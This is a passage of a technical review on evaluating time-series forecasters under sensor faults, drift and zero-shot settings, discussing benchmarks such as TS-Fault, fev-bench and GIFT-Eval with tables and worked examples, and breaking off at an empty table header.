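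Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TS-Fault*, tested 21 forecasters on the four ETT datasets, Electricity and Weather, with a context window of 336 steps and a horizon of 96. They distinguish four modes of failure:

- Time-warped shock: a spike, burst or brief shift appears in one part of the window and is displaced or stretched in time.
- Dependency fracture: several variables react to a common event, but with the wrong delays, strengths or signs relative to one another.
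- Regime-transition missingness: trend, seasonal pattern and noise change partway through the window, and blocks of readings around the change go missing.
- Cascading failure: a faulty sensor's error spreads with a delay to other variables, which then lose readings too.

The shock and dependency modes are classed as observation-level faults, which affect only the readings. The other two are classed as mechanism-level faults, which change the process behind the data. Each mode has five levels of difficulty, and each combination of dataset, mode and level has 20 pairs of clean and faulted windows. A score is used to place the faults in stretches that are near change points, peaks or troughs, that have a lot of movement, or whose removal most alters a reference model's forecast.

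The table shows ten of the 21 models. N-BEATS is a deep network of fully connected layers, TCN is a convolutional network, and LSTM is a recurrent network. The ratio is the faulted MSE divided by the clean MSE, averaged over datasets.

| Forecaster | Clean MSE | Faulted MSE | Ratio | Clean rank | Robustness rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N-BEATS | 0.449 | 21.6 | 55 | 1 | 7 |
| TimesFM | 0.516 | 162.7 | 555 | 2 | 18 |
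| iTransformer | 0.529 | 83.2 | 272 | 3 | 21 |
| DLinear | 0.562 | 66.9 | 197 | 7 | 20 |
| Chronos | 0.613 | 165.6 | 513 | 11 | 17 |
| GRU | 0.680 | 0.775 | 1.14 | 12 | 3 |
| Moirai | 0.682 | 153.1 | 366 | 13 | 10 |
| LSTM | 0.733 | 0.780 | 1.07 | 14 | 2 |
| TCN | 0.874 | 7.39 | 7.9 | 16 | 1 |
| Naive | 1.238 | 129.5 | 106 | 21 | 4 |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that forecasters that are more accurate on clean data tend to be more fragile. The rank correlation between accuracy on clean data and robustness is −0.544, on a scale from −1 (reversed order) to 1 (same order). Pretrained forecasters are both the most accurate on clean data and the most fragile. They also find that severe failures occur only in the mechanism-level modes. Of the 884 cases in which the error rose at least tenfold, 537 were in the regime mode and 347 in the cascade mode.

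### What the regime mode rewards

In all four modes the target is the original future. For a shock or a broken dependency this makes sense, because only the readings are wrong. In the regime mode, however, the history moves to a new trend, level and seasonal pattern while the future stays in the old regime. The trend in the window, for example, becomes

$$\tilde T_t=T_t+\Delta_\beta\,(t-\tau)+\Delta_b$$

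after the switch at time τ, where $\Delta_\beta$ changes the slope and $\Delta_b$ the level.

Suppose a series around 50 moves to 60 in the last third of the window. A forecaster that follows the recent readings predicts 60, and one that ignores them predicts 50. If the regime really has changed, future values will be near 60 and the first forecaster is right. In TS-Fault, future values are near 50, so the forecast of 60 has a squared error of about 100.

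Zhao and colleagues give the example of a power grid that enters emergency operation. Such a grid doesn't return to normal at the exact moment the forecast begins, and French demand didn't either in the 2020 lockdown. The regime mode tests whether a forecaster can disregard a false history. This is a fair test for badly corrupted data, but it doesn't measure adaptation to a real regime change, and a model chosen for its high rank here could be a poor choice where regimes do change. The cascade mode has a similar flaw, since its fault is described as shifting the true state of the downstream variables, yet their future values are unaffected.

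A forecaster that ignored its input and always gave the training mean would have a ratio of 1. LSTM and GRU come close to this. On ETTh1, LSTM's MSE is 0.92 on faulted input and almost the same on clean input, while always forecasting the mean of a standardised series would give an MSE of roughly 1. Zhao and colleagues credit the smoothing effect of the recurrent state. A simpler reason is that the standard LSTM and GRU keep every value of that state between −1 and 1, which limits how far their forecasts can follow extreme inputs. If so, rescaling each window should remove the protection, because it multiplies the output by the window's standard deviation. Windmann's team found this on ETTh1, where adding RevIN raised GRU's worst-scenario degradation from 1.06 to 1.27.

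### How extreme the faults are

Faulted errors above 100 are very large for standardised data, and the naive rule shows what they imply. Since this rule repeats the last reading, its error reveals how far the fault has moved that reading. On ETTh1 its MSE rises from 1.2 to an average of 184.7 over the four modes. The shock and dependency modes hardly affect it, so the regime and cascade modes must average about 368. If the data are standardised, as the clean errors suggest, the last reading is typically off by

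$$\sqrt{368-1.2}\approx 19$$

standard deviations. The same calculation over all six datasets gives about 5 standard deviations at the mildest level of difficulty and 24 at the hardest. The strongest constant offset in SensorFault-Bench is 0.75.

The changed slope is a likely cause. An extra 0.1 standard deviations per hour moves the series by 20 standard deviations within 200 hours of the switch, and the forecast starts from there. An operator who compared readings with their historical range would notice many of these windows before any forecaster used them. The size of the injected changes, as much as their kind, may therefore explain why all the tenfold failures fall in two modes. Giving all four modes faults that move the readings equally far could separate the two effects, but Zhao and colleagues did not do this.

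### Are pretrained forecasters the most fragile?

TimesFM, Chronos and Moirai have the three highest average ratios and the three highest faulted errors. They also have the highest median increases within the regime mode, from 46,000% to 87,000%, and within the cascade mode. Their faulted errors exceed those of the naive rule, slightly at the mildest level (a mean MSE of 12.3 to 14.0 against 12.2) and by more at the hardest (320 to 358 against 284). This pattern would arise if the models continued the injected trend beyond the last reading, as they should when a trend is real.

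The robustness ranking is different, with iTransformer last, DLinear second to last and Moirai tenth. On clean data, TimesFM is the only pretrained model near the top, while Chronos is eleventh and Moirai thirteenth. Under shocks, the three pretrained models have median increases of 2–8%, compared with 13% for PatchTST. Zhao and colleagues cite the original 2024 versions of all three, so the results do not cover Chronos-2, TimesFM 2.5 or Moirai 2.0.

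The robustness ranking uses each model's median percentage increase in error, apparently over all combinations of dataset, mode and level. Half of these combinations belong to modes that barely change the error and half to modes that multiply it, so the median falls between the two groups and is a poor measure of either. This would explain why the naive rule ranks fourth with a faulted MSE of 129.5, while Autoformer, an older transformer with a faulted MSE of 24.2, ranks eighth.

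A percentage increase also has the clean error in its denominator. If all 21 models had the same faulted error, the most accurate one on clean data would show the largest increase, and the correlation would be −1. So the correlation of −0.544 does not mean that accurate models make larger errors under faults. Ranking the models by mean faulted MSE instead gives a correlation with the clean ranking of about +0.05. Across TS-Fault as a whole, then, clean accuracy does not predict accuracy under faults, which is less worrying than if the more accurate models did worse.

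Accuracy on clean data remains a useful guide to accuracy under faults of moderate size. In TS-Fault's shock and dependency modes, the clean and faulted rankings correlate at 0.925 and 0.952. In SensorFault-Bench, the correlation between clean MSE and MSE under each model's worst fault is 0.71 on the turbine, 0.64 on ETTh1, 0.71 on Traffic and only 0.11 on Beijing air. These values are rough because they come from seven forecasters. On Beijing air, GRU has both the lowest clean error and the lowest error under its worst fault, so accuracy and robustness can go together, contrary to what Zhao and colleagues conclude from their own 21 models.

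## How can test data be divided so that the effect of drift shows?

A tester can add a sensor fault to a recorded window because the fault doesn't change the true future values. Drift changes those values too, so measuring its effect on real data means comparing forecasts made at different times, under different conditions or in different places. The usual test splits the record once by date and reports one average error for everything after the split, so it doesn't make these comparisons.

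That average can hide a large rise in error after a change. In the AR(1) example, the forecaster that keeps the old mean has a 24-step MSE of 11.1 before the change in level and 110.2 after it. If the change comes nine tenths of the way through the test period, the average is 21.0, the same as for a forecaster whose MSE stays at 21.0 throughout. A calm test period can also hide the fact that a forecaster is outdated, as happened when the AR(1) coefficient fell to 0.3.

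The four main options are to forecast from several dates, score each regime separately, hold out whole series or places, and add an artificial shift to the test data.

### Several forecast origins

The forecast origin is the last date whose data the forecaster may use. In rolling-origin evaluation, the tester moves this date forward through the test period and forecasts again each time. *Forecasting Daily Household Electricity Demand in a Hot-Arid City* (2026), for example, uses 48 origins one week apart and forecasts the next 30 days for 38 houses from each, which gives 54,720 forecasts per model. The tester can then compare the error across origins to see whether and when it rises.

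The spacing of the origins also affects which changes the test can show. In the household test, every origin falls on a Sunday, so the next-day score covers only Mondays. A change in how people use electricity at weekends would barely affect that score, but the 7-day and 30-day scores would reflect it because they cover weekends.

Many testers also refit the models at each origin. The error then depends on how well regular updates repair the damage from drift, which a frozen model's error would include. The difference between the two errors can be small. In *Understanding Key Features of Time Series Foundation Models from Epidemic Forecasting*, Jafari, Fox and colleagues (2026) forecast influenza-like illness in ten US regions with PatchTST. Refitting it every 10 steps instead of every 200 lowered the average MSE from 0.439 to 0.422.

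Refitting can change which model wins. *Rolling-Origin Validation Reverses Model Rankings in Multi-Step PM10 Forecasting* (2026) reports that XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees, looked good on a single split by date at one air-quality station in Elche, Spain. With rolling origins, seasonal ARIMA beat it at every horizon. Monahan and da Silva (2026), in *Quantifying Protocol-Induced Uncertainty in Comparative Predictive-Model Evaluation*, repeated the comparison at 425 European stations and added the naive rule as a third model. They fitted each model once in one version of the test and every month in the other, and scored both versions on the same dates. The model that won on most of the seven horizons differed between the versions at 35.3% of stations. Moving the monthly refit by fifteen days changed the winner at only 4.9%.

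Monahan and da Silva concluded that the delay between training and testing was not the main source of the difference, after also trying training data that ran right up to the test. In the version with a single fit, the delay was about 637 days at the median station, which could have left the parameters outdated. Rankings were least stable at stations where the models were about equally accurate, so some of the changes in the top-ranked model involved near-ties.

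Their study also shows that two papers can report different best models simply because they test on different dates. They measured changes in ranking on a scale from 0 (same order) to 2 (reversed order). Switching between the two versions of the test gave a change of 0.801. In an early attempt at the fifteen-day comparison, the scored dates moved together with the refit dates, and the change was 0.721. When they held the scored dates fixed, it was 0.230.

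A fuller design trains several models, each on data up to a different date, and tests every model on every period. Holzinger and Colletti (2026), in *Drift Happens*, call the resulting table a temporal drift matrix. It helps show whether a rise in error comes from an outdated model or a difficult period. Suppose a model trained on data through 2023 has an MSE of 20 on data from 2024 and 30 on data from 2025. If a model trained through 2024 also has an MSE of 30 on the 2025 data, then 2025 is probably just harder to forecast. If the newer model has an MSE of 20 instead, the older one had probably become outdated. The comparison isn't perfect, because the newer model has also had more training data.

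### Test pools for separate regimes

Forecast origins divide the test data by date. When a regime recurs, as rush hours and weekends do, a tester can instead group all the test windows from that regime and score them together.

Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Do Time Series Foundation Model Benchmarks Hide Regime-Dependent Failures?*, a paper from a workshop of the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, did this for traffic speed. They used two standard datasets with readings every five minutes, METR-LA from Los Angeles and PEMS-BAY from the San Francisco Bay Area, and drew their sensors from the 50 most congestion-prone in each. They counted a target period as free flow if every speed in it was above 55 miles per hour (mph), as congested if every speed was below 25, and as a transition otherwise. The table gives the MAE in mph for forecasts one hour ahead:

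| Forecaster | PEMS-BAY, all periods | PEMS-BAY, transitions | METR-LA, all periods | METR-LA, transitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-T5 | 3.07 | 11.04 | 5.77 | 9.83 |
| Chronos-Bolt | 3.04 | 11.11 | 6.20 | 9.99 |
| Moirai 1.1 | 3.09 | 11.33 | 5.84 | 9.72 |
| Historical lookup | 3.11 | 11.05 | 12.90 | 9.47 |

On PEMS-BAY, an average error of 3 mph includes errors of about 11 mph during transitions, when drivers and dispatchers most need a forecast. The average is low because most of the data is free flow, where the pretrained models' error was only 1.2–1.4 mph.

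This criticism of pretrained forecasters is weaker than it appears, because the historical lookup, which forecasts from what followed similar speeds at the same sensor in the training data, did no better in transitions. The pools also depend on the outcome, which nobody knows when the forecast is made. Suppose that speed stays at 65 mph on nine mornings out of ten and falls to 35 on the tenth, with no warning. Forecasting 65 every day gives the lowest possible average absolute error, 3 mph, but sorting the mornings by outcome gives this forecast an error of 0 in free flow and 30 in the transition. Pools based on what is known at the time of the forecast, such as the calendar or the current speed, avoid this problem.

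The evidence on uncertainty is stronger. Intervals that should contain the true speed 90% of the time did so in only 54.9% of Chronos-Bolt's transition forecasts on PEMS-BAY, compared with 81.7% for the historical lookup in the same pool. Near the onset of congestion, speed tends to either stay high or collapse, and Wang and colleagues found that the pretrained models centred their intervals between the two. Mixing in samples from the lookup raised Chronos-Bolt's coverage to 71.2% but made the intervals roughly 50–80% wider.

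### Held-out series and places

The spatial shift described earlier calls for a test on series that the model has not trained on. Jafari and colleagues compared the two kinds of split directly. In one, they trained models on the earlier years of all ten regions and tested them on later years. In the other, they trained on some regions and tested on the rest. One week ahead, the MSE was:

| Forecaster | Later years, same regions | Held-out regions | Increase |
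|---|---|---|---|
| PatchTST | 0.127 | 0.166 | 31% |
| LSTM | 0.122 | 0.197 | 61% |
| Chronos-T5-base, zero-shot | 0.151 | 0.218 | 44% |

They attribute the higher errors to the difficulty of generalising to unseen regions. But Chronos had not trained on any of the ten regions, and its error still rose by 44%, so the held-out test data are apparently harder to forecast. Relative to Chronos, PatchTST lost no accuracy on the new regions, while the LSTM lost some. A zero-shot model is therefore a useful control in this kind of test, and it takes little effort to add.

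The same caution applies to any shift that a tester creates by sorting existing data. *ControlledShifts* (2026), a benchmark for predicting the paths of road users, gives a general method of describing every example by some characteristic, training on the ordinary examples and testing on the unusual ones. The paper argues that only the shift then varies, because the format and quality of the data stay the same. However, unusual examples can also be intrinsically harder, and resplitting doesn't remove that difference.

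### Shifts added to the test data

A tester who adds an artificial shift knows its size and timing. In *TEFL*, Huang, Fang and colleagues (2026) added a steadily growing shift to the second half of three datasets and, in a separate test, 30 shocks that each faded over 192 steps. Their method uses the model's own recent errors to correct new forecasts. Averaged over five forecasters, it lowered the MAE by 13.0–19.5% on the shifted data, compared with 4.7–6.0% on the original data.

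This supports using recent errors when a series drifts, but it doesn't measure how drift affects a forecaster that wasn't trained on it. Huang and colleagues retrained every model on the altered data, and a training set normally covers more than half of the record, so it included part of the shift.

TTFBench, which *DBCM* (2026) uses to test a method of adapting forecasters during use, leaves the training and validation data unchanged and adds trends, seasonal patterns, regime changes and noise only to the test data. One reason to add them is that the original test data in standard benchmarks often contains only mild shifts. On this modified data, the adaptation method lowered DLinear's average MSE by 6%, from 0.4068 to 0.3825.

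Even with a known shift, a higher error does not prove that the forecaster has become worse. Lin, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Average Error through Oracle-Informed Stress Tests for Time-Series Forecasting*, separate two causes. Given the information available at the forecast date, the expected squared error is

$$\mathbb E\big[(y-\hat y)^2\big]=\underbrace{\operatorname{Var}(y)}_{\text{unpredictable part}}+\underbrace{(\hat y-\mathbb E[y])^2}_{\text{distance from the best forecast}}.$$

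In the AR(1) example, distance accounts for the whole increase of 99.1 after the change in level. If only the noise grows, the distance stays the same and retraining the point forecast can't help.

Nobody knows the best possible forecast for real data, so Lin and colleagues generated pairs of artificial series that differ in one setting and tested 24 forecasters on them. When regimes switched more often, 14 of the 24 had a higher MSE even though their forecasts had moved closer to the best possible ones. When the links between four series were strengthened in another experiment, distance from the best forecast explained only 0.7–3.9% of the increase in expected error. This was partly by design, since stronger links spread noise further in the linear systems they used. They also selected five patterns from their first results and tested them on three new batches of series, but only one pattern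 held in all three.

### Wild-Time and WOODS

Two benchmarks from 2022 set the pattern for much of this work, though neither is mainly about forecasting. *Wild-Time* (Yao, Choi and colleagues, 2022) collects five datasets in which the data change gradually over years: school yearbook photos, satellite images, hospital records, news headlines and titles of scientific papers. The tasks are all classification, such as assigning a headline to a news category. The main test trains models on everything before a fixed date and reports their average and worst scores across later periods. A second test trains models at successive dates and scores each on the next few periods.

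Yao and colleagues found that performance was on average 20% lower on later data than on held-out data from the training period, and none of the 13 methods they tried closed the gap. They chose only datasets in which performance dropped substantially, so the figure is not an estimate of how often drift does harm.

*WOODS* (Gagnon-Audet, Ahuja and colleagues, 2022) assembled ten datasets and distinguished two ways to divide data. Source domains separate the people, devices or laboratories that produced the data, while time domains separate conditions within one series, such as day and night. Nine of the ten tasks are classification. The tenth is forecasting Australian electricity consumption, with each month as one domain and holidays as a thirteenth. In this task, the root mean squared error rose from 232 to 397 under the shift, and the best of three methods designed for such shifts reduced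 it only to 394. Because all 13 domains were in the training data, the task tests forecasting under rare conditions, especially holidays, rather than entirely new ones.

Most later benchmarks of this kind also left out forecasting. *HAROOD* (2025) covers recognizing human activities from sensor data, and Holzinger and Colletti tested their drift matrices on images and text. They found that the models most accurate within the training period lost accuracy fastest, while frozen pretrained models started out less accurate but declined more slowly. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Time Series* (Wu, Teng and colleagues, 2025) surveys the methods proposed for time series, and its authors called it the first comprehensive review. For forecasting, *Impermanent* (Garza and Rosillo, 2026) extends the use of several forecast origins by scoring forecasts as new data arrive.

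In 2022, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues could not test whether large-scale pretraining helps against shifts in time series, because no such pretrained models existed yet.

### Nine shifts in road traffic

Bishi and colleagues studied that question for Chronos-2 and TimesFM 2.5, with both models' parameters frozen. They also asked whether the measured size of a shift predicts how much it degrades the forecasts, which would help anyone monitoring a forecaster.

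Bishi's team used METR-LA, PEMS-BAY and LargeST-SD, which contains vehicle counts recorded every 15 minutes by 716 sensors around San Diego. The models received the last 512 readings from each sensor and forecast the next 12. For each dataset, the team compared weekdays with weekends, peak hours with off-peak hours, and most of the sensors with a held-out cluster of neighbouring sensors. For the first two comparisons, a window entered a pool only if all 12 target values belonged to that pool's regime. Both pools came from the same test period. Degradation is the percentage by which the MAE in the second pool exceeds that in the first.

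They measured the size of a shift mainly by the Wasserstein-1 distance, which is the average distance that readings have to move to turn one distribution into the other:

$$W_1(\mu,\nu)=\int_0^1\big|F_\mu^{-1}(u)-F_\nu^{-1}(u)\big|\,du,$$

where $F^{-1}(u)$ is the quantile at level u. With equal numbers of readings, one sorts both sets, pairs them off and averages the differences. If a sensor counts 20, 60 and 100 vehicles at three times on a weekday and 10, 50 and 90 at the weekend, the distance is 10. If it counts 100, 20 and 60 at the weekend, the distance is zero, because sorting removes the order. The busiest time of day could therefore move by hours without affecting the measure.

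The table gives the distance in mph for the first two datasets and in vehicles per 15 minutes for the third, so distances are comparable only within a dataset:

| Dataset | Second pool | Distance | Chronos-2 | TimesFM 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR-LA | Weekends | 4.3 | −1.5% | −4.5% |
| METR-LA | Off-peak | 6.8 | −28.3% | −35.5% |
| METR-LA | Held-out sensors | 5.5 | +18.7% | +20.6% |
| PEMS-BAY | Weekends | 4.2 | −51.4% | −48.1% |
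| PEMS-BAY | Off-peak | 7.4 | −52.9% | −54.7% |
| PEMS-BAY | Held-out sensors | 3.5 | −19.9% | −20.1% |
| LargeST-SD | Weekends | 55.1 | +28.6% | +8.4% |
| LargeST-SD | Off-peak | 142.2 | −33.7% | −35.2% |
| LargeST-SD | Held-out sensors | 92.6 | −26.1% | −25.7% |

Seven of the nine shifts raised neither model's error. The weekend shift on LargeST-SD has the smallest distance in that dataset, but it degraded Chronos-2 more than any other shift. The evidence that it degraded TimesFM is weaker. When Bishi's team resampled whole days, the interval for TimesFM's degradation was −2% to 20%, compared with 13% to 45% for Chronos-2.

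The weekend shift also changed which model was best. On LargeST-SD, Chronos-2 ranked second of six models on weekdays but fifth at weekends, when a historical average moved ahead of both pretrained forecasters. The rank correlation between the weekday and weekend orders was 0.333, compared with 0.867 or more for each of the other eight shifts. A model chosen on weekday data would have been a poor choice for weekends, and the distance would not have shown this.

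### Does the size of a shift predict the damage?

Across the nine shifts, the rank correlation between distance and degradation was −0.47, so larger shifts tended to come with lower errors. Off-peak traffic differs most from peak traffic and is also easier to forecast, so the correlation doesn't mean that large shifts are good for a forecaster.

To allow for differences in difficulty, Bishi and colleagues also compared each model with the historical average, which relies on the timestamp and past readings. A model's skill is 1 minus its MAE divided by that of the historical average, so 0 means equally accurate and a negative value means worse. For LargeST-SD, the published losses of skill imply the following weekday values:

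| Forecaster | Weekday MAE | Weekend MAE | Weekday skill | Weekend skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Historical average | 31.2 | 21.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Chronos-2 | 20.3 | 26.1 | 0.35 | −0.21 |
| TimesFM 2.5 | 22.0 | 23.8 | 0.30 | −0.10 |

Weekends were about 31% easier for the historical average to forecast, so the raw figure of 29% understates how badly Chronos-2 did on them. On the held-out sensors of METR-LA, the historical average lost even more accuracy than the pretrained models did. Those sensors are harder to forecast, so the raw figures overstate how badly the pretrained models did on them.

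Across all nine shifts, the correlation between distance and loss of skill was 0.02. Taking difficulty into account removes the negative relation but does not produce a positive one.

Nine shifts are too few to settle the question, though. With nine points, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.7 to be significant at the 5% level, so a moderate relation could easily go unnoticed. The shifts also aren't independent, since they come from three datasets of Californian traffic. Some of the counts depend on choices in the analysis. With other groupings of the sensors, the held-out result on LargeST-SD changes sign, leaving six harmless shifts. The MAE also makes quiet periods look easier to forecast, because their readings are smaller. Relative to the size of the readings, Chronos-2's error on LargeST-SD was 63% higher off-peak than at peak hours.

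Bishi's team attribute the weak relation to affine equivariance. The models' rescaling removes changes in level and scale, which account for much of the distance. This must be part of the explanation, but if it were all of it, the distance between rescaled windows should predict degradation better, and the team found a correlation of −0.56 between the two. Rescaling does not remove differences in difficulty, and the distance still ignores the order of the readings, which a forecaster depends on.

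Distance may work better for comparing whole datasets. Bishi and colleagues cite an earlier study that found a correlation across datasets of above 0.60 between Wasserstein distance and the loss of pretrained forecasters.

### What went wrong at weekends

To find out whether the weekend failure comes from too little data or from the wrong data, Bishi's team retrained Graph WaveNet, a network that combines readings from connected sensors. They gave it training sets of equal size and tested it on LargeST-SD weekends, with three random seeds each:

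| Training data | Weekend MAE |
|---|---|
| Random subset that includes weekends | 15.35 ± 0.27 |
| Weekends only | 15.60 ± 0.13 |
| Weekdays only | 29.27 ± 2.63 |

With equal amounts of data, leaving weekends out of training almost doubled the error. Training on all the weekdays, a larger set, still gave an error of 24.67. For this network, the missing regime clearly matters more than the amount of data. The same explanation is less certain for Chronos-2, which trained on other series and rescales every window. With the same kind of rescaling, Graph WaveNet's gap between weekdays and weekends narrowed from 43% to 26%, but its weekend MAE was still 27.85.

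Adapting Chronos-2 during use also failed. The method adds a small set of parameters and adjusts them by one training step on each context window, without using future values. Bishi's team prepared it on weekday data, where it lowered the quantile loss by 13.1%. On weekend data, it raised that loss by 8.3% and the MAE from 26.14 to 27.80.

A simple rule that chose the forecaster by type of day did better. The day of the week is known in advance, so the team used whichever of three forecasters did best on validation data for weekdays and for weekends. This was Chronos-2 for weekdays and the historical average for weekends. The rule lowered the weekend MAE to 21.57 and the MAE over the whole test period from 21.70 with Chronos-2 alone to 20.46. Graph WaveNet with ordinary training was still better, at 18.50. The rule needs the same sensors' data from past weekends, so the combined system is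 no longer purely zero-shot.

The failure occurs mostly on Saturdays. Chronos-2's error was 67% higher on Saturdays than on weekdays, but only 2% higher on Sundays. TimesFM's error was 34% higher on Saturdays and 10% lower on Sundays.

The length of the context window is a possible explanation, though Bishi and colleagues do not propose it. On LargeST-SD, 512 readings cover 128 hours, or five days and eight hours. The window for a forecast made at noon on Saturday starts at 4 a.m. on Monday, so it contains five working days and no earlier Saturday. At noon on Sunday, the window includes all of Saturday, which is a much better guide to a Sunday than a Friday is. The damage also grew with the horizon, reaching 51% for Chronos-2 three hours ahead. This is consistent with the explanation, because a longer forecast depends more on the daily pattern and less on the latest reading.

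The two speed datasets complicate this explanation. Because 512 readings cover only about 43 hours in these datasets, Saturday forecasts also lack data from an earlier Saturday, yet weekends did not raise the error. The missing Saturday may matter less here because the forecasts reach only one hour ahead and the historical average was also more accurate at weekends than over the whole test period. Bishi's team tried shorter windows on LargeST-SD but no longer ones. Cutting the window to 48 hours changed the weekend MAE by only about 3%, which would be consistent with both windows lacking the useful information. A window of at least 180 hours would include the same hours of the previous Saturday for every step of the forecast. If the Saturday error then fell sharply while the Sunday error barely changed, the short context would be the likely cause.

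## Why are forecasters tested on series they were never trained on, and what has this found?

Holding out a few sensors or regions, as in the previous section, is a small version of the zero-shot test, now the main test in research on pretrained forecasters. Pretrained models lead the large public zero-shot benchmarks, but smaller studies have found datasets on which the seasonal naive rule beats them.

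### The argument for zero-shot testing

The case for the test has four steps:

1. A model tested on later data from its own training dataset can score well because it has learned that dataset's stable patterns.
2. A model that never trained on the dataset cannot have learned those patterns from it.
3. If such a model still forecasts well, it must be using knowledge that transfers from other series.
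4. Many users need forecasts for new series with little history, where transferable knowledge matters most.

Suppose a model stores a road sensor's average count for each hour and ignores the context window. The sensor counts about 80 vehicles an hour by day and 40 by night, with a noise variance of 25. As long as this pattern lasts, the model's MSE on later dates is 25, the lowest possible. On a sensor with the opposite pattern, its forecasts are off by about 40 vehicles every hour and its MSE is 1,625. Splitting the first sensor's data by date would not reveal this weakness. *FoundTS* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) gives the same reason for zero-shot tests, which it describes as assessing whether a model has learned general knowledge in pretraining.

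Forecasters in cloud computing may have to predict series they were never trained on, because many of those series exist only briefly (Toner, Lee and colleagues, 2025, *Performance of Zero-Shot Time Series Foundation Models on Cloud Data*). *CLOUDADV*, a 2026 paper on choosing server sizes, adds that after drift, a model trained for one customer becomes reliable again only once its operator has detected the change, collected new data, retrained the model and redeployed it.

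### What a zero-shot score leaves open

A dataset can be new to a model and still closely resemble its training data. In *How Foundational are Foundation Models for Time Series Forecasting?*, Karaouli, Coquenet and colleagues (2025) tested TimesFM on artificial sums of sine waves. Its MAE at 128 steps was 0.13 and 0.15 on two datasets where the waves combined into a short repeating cycle, and 1.13 and 0.89 on two where they did not. Karaouli and colleagues conclude that accuracy depends on how similar the target is to the pretraining data. But the harder datasets also had cycles too long to fit in the context window, which would raise any model's error.

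The zero-shot label also doesn't specify what a system may use besides its parameters. *Tracing the Evidence Behind Zero-Shot Time-Series Forecasting* (Kong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the label covers a language model prompted with numbers, a pretrained forecaster, and a system that looks up similar series in an external store while forecasting. All three leave their parameters unchanged, but a system with a well-matched store has information the others lack. The paper proposes separate leaderboard tracks for such systems.

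Even without a store, a model gets information about the target from its context window, which can now be very long. *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), a technical report on a model for data tables, describes a forecasting test with a context of up to 32,768 values. In an hourly series, that covers 3.7 years, almost four times the 8,640 hours in ETTh1's training part. A zero-shot model can therefore receive more of the target series as input than a full-shot model trains on, and may pick up the series' stable patterns from it.

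Zero-shot benchmarks are a weak test of forecasting with little history. One of the largest, fev-bench, requires at least 2H + 1 past values before its first forecast, where H is the number of time steps to predict. For an hourly series with a horizon of 168 hours, that is about two weeks of data. Another, TIME, discards series that are short for their sampling interval.

Finally, testing a model on a new dataset doesn't necessarily test how it handles change over time. A zero-shot test on a stable series involves spatial shift but no drift, so a model can pass it and still fail when the series changes, as Chronos-2 did on San Diego weekends. A zero-shot model may have an advantage under drift because it has no parameters fitted to the target's past that could become outdated, but an average over all test dates doesn't measure that advantage.

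### How the benchmarks work

The GIFT-Eval benchmark (Aksu, Woo and colleagues, 2024) has 97 tasks, each a combination of dataset, sampling interval and horizon. Short horizons are used in 55 tasks. The other 42 reuse some of the same data with horizons 10 or 15 times as long, so a dataset with a 48-step task may also have tasks of 480 and 720 steps. Models are tested on the last 10% of each dataset, which they forecast in consecutive, non-overlapping windows.

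*fev-bench* (Shchur, Ansari and colleagues, 2025) rarely uses the same dataset for more than one task, because such repeats produce correlated results. Its 100 tasks come from 96 datasets, and 46 of the tasks include covariates, which are extra inputs such as prices or promotions. Each task has between 1 and 20 forecast dates, with more for datasets that contain few series.

Both benchmarks scale errors by those of the seasonal naive rule. With $E_r$ for a model's error on task r and $B_r$ for the rule's error, fev-bench's skill score over R tasks is

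$$\text{skill}=1-\left(\prod_{r=1}^{R}\frac{E_r}{B_r}\right)^{1/R}.$$

If a model's errors on three tasks are 0.5, 0.8 and 2 times the rule's, the geometric mean of the ratios is 0.93 and the skill is 7%. The ordinary average is 1.1, which would make the model look 10% worse than the rule, because doubling an error raises that average by more than halving an error lowers it. fev-bench also limits each ratio to between 0.01 and 100 so that one extreme task cannot determine the result.

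A forecaster can get a high skill score without learning much. For example, in an hourly random walk, each value is the last one plus fresh noise. The naive rule repeats the last value, so its error h hours ahead has a standard deviation √h times that of the noise. The seasonal naive rule repeats the value from 24 hours earlier, so its error has a standard deviation √24 times that of the noise at every step. Averaged over a 24-hour forecast, the naive rule's MAE is 0.69 times that of the seasonal naive rule, which gives it a skill of 31% relative to that rule on a series with no pattern to learn.

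FoundTS, by contrast, runs zero-shot, few-shot and full-shot tests on the same data. It used 14 datasets, including the ETT family, Electricity and Traffic, and its successor TSFM-Bench has 21. Li and colleagues report plain MSE and MAE instead of skill scores. They tried several context lengths and report the best result for each horizon, which favours models whose error varies most with context length. These datasets are widely used, so they are also more likely to be in a pretraining collection, a problem that a later section covers.

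Qiao, Pan and colleagues (2026) built TIME, a benchmark of 98 tasks, from 50 datasets that researchers had rarely or never used for such tests. They chose forecast horizons to suit each application, with help from a language model. Their quality checks flag series that are nearly constant or indistinguishable from random noise, and people make the final decision. An automatic filter replaces any value more than nine interquartile ranges from the local median. For normally distributed values, that is about 12 standard deviations, so the filter leaves ordinary spikes in place. This cleaning makes scores easier to interpret, but it prevents the benchmark from testing how well a model handles the worst sensor faults.

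Qiao and colleagues also group series by pattern, such as a strong trend or seasonality, rather than only by industry. As an example of why averages are not enough, they give a TimesFM 2.5 forecast that had a good MASE of 0.662 but missed the series' distinctive spikes.

### Which models lead

When GIFT-Eval began, pretrained models did not perform best everywhere. The table shows each model's CRPS, as reported by Aksu and colleagues, relative to that of the seasonal naive rule (lower is better). Only PatchTST was trained on each dataset, though there was some overlap between the datasets and the other three models' pretraining data.

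| Forecaster (2024 versions) | Short horizon | Medium | Long | Web and cloud data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchTST, trained | 0.628 | 0.519 | 0.437 | 0.518 |
| Moirai, large | 0.602 | 0.625 | 0.539 | 0.742 |
| Chronos, large | 0.586 | 0.751 | 0.621 | 0.791 |
| TimesFM | 0.645 | 0.814 | 0.654 | 0.976 |

Chronos and Moirai were ahead only at short horizons. Chronos and TimesFM lost at longer horizons, which Aksu and colleagues attribute to errors accumulating as these models feed their own forecasts back in as input.

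Two years later, pretrained models have a clear lead on fev-bench. The next table comes from the November 2026 revision of the paper. A model's win rate is the share of its comparisons with other models, across all tasks, in which it has the lower quantile loss. TiRex is a pretrained recurrent network, and Toto is a pretrained transformer from the software company Datadog. TFT and CatBoost are trained on each task; TFT is also a transformer, while CatBoost combines decision trees. The statistical ensemble combines classical methods.

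| Forecaster | Win rate | Skill, quantile loss | Skill, MASE |
|---|---|---|---|
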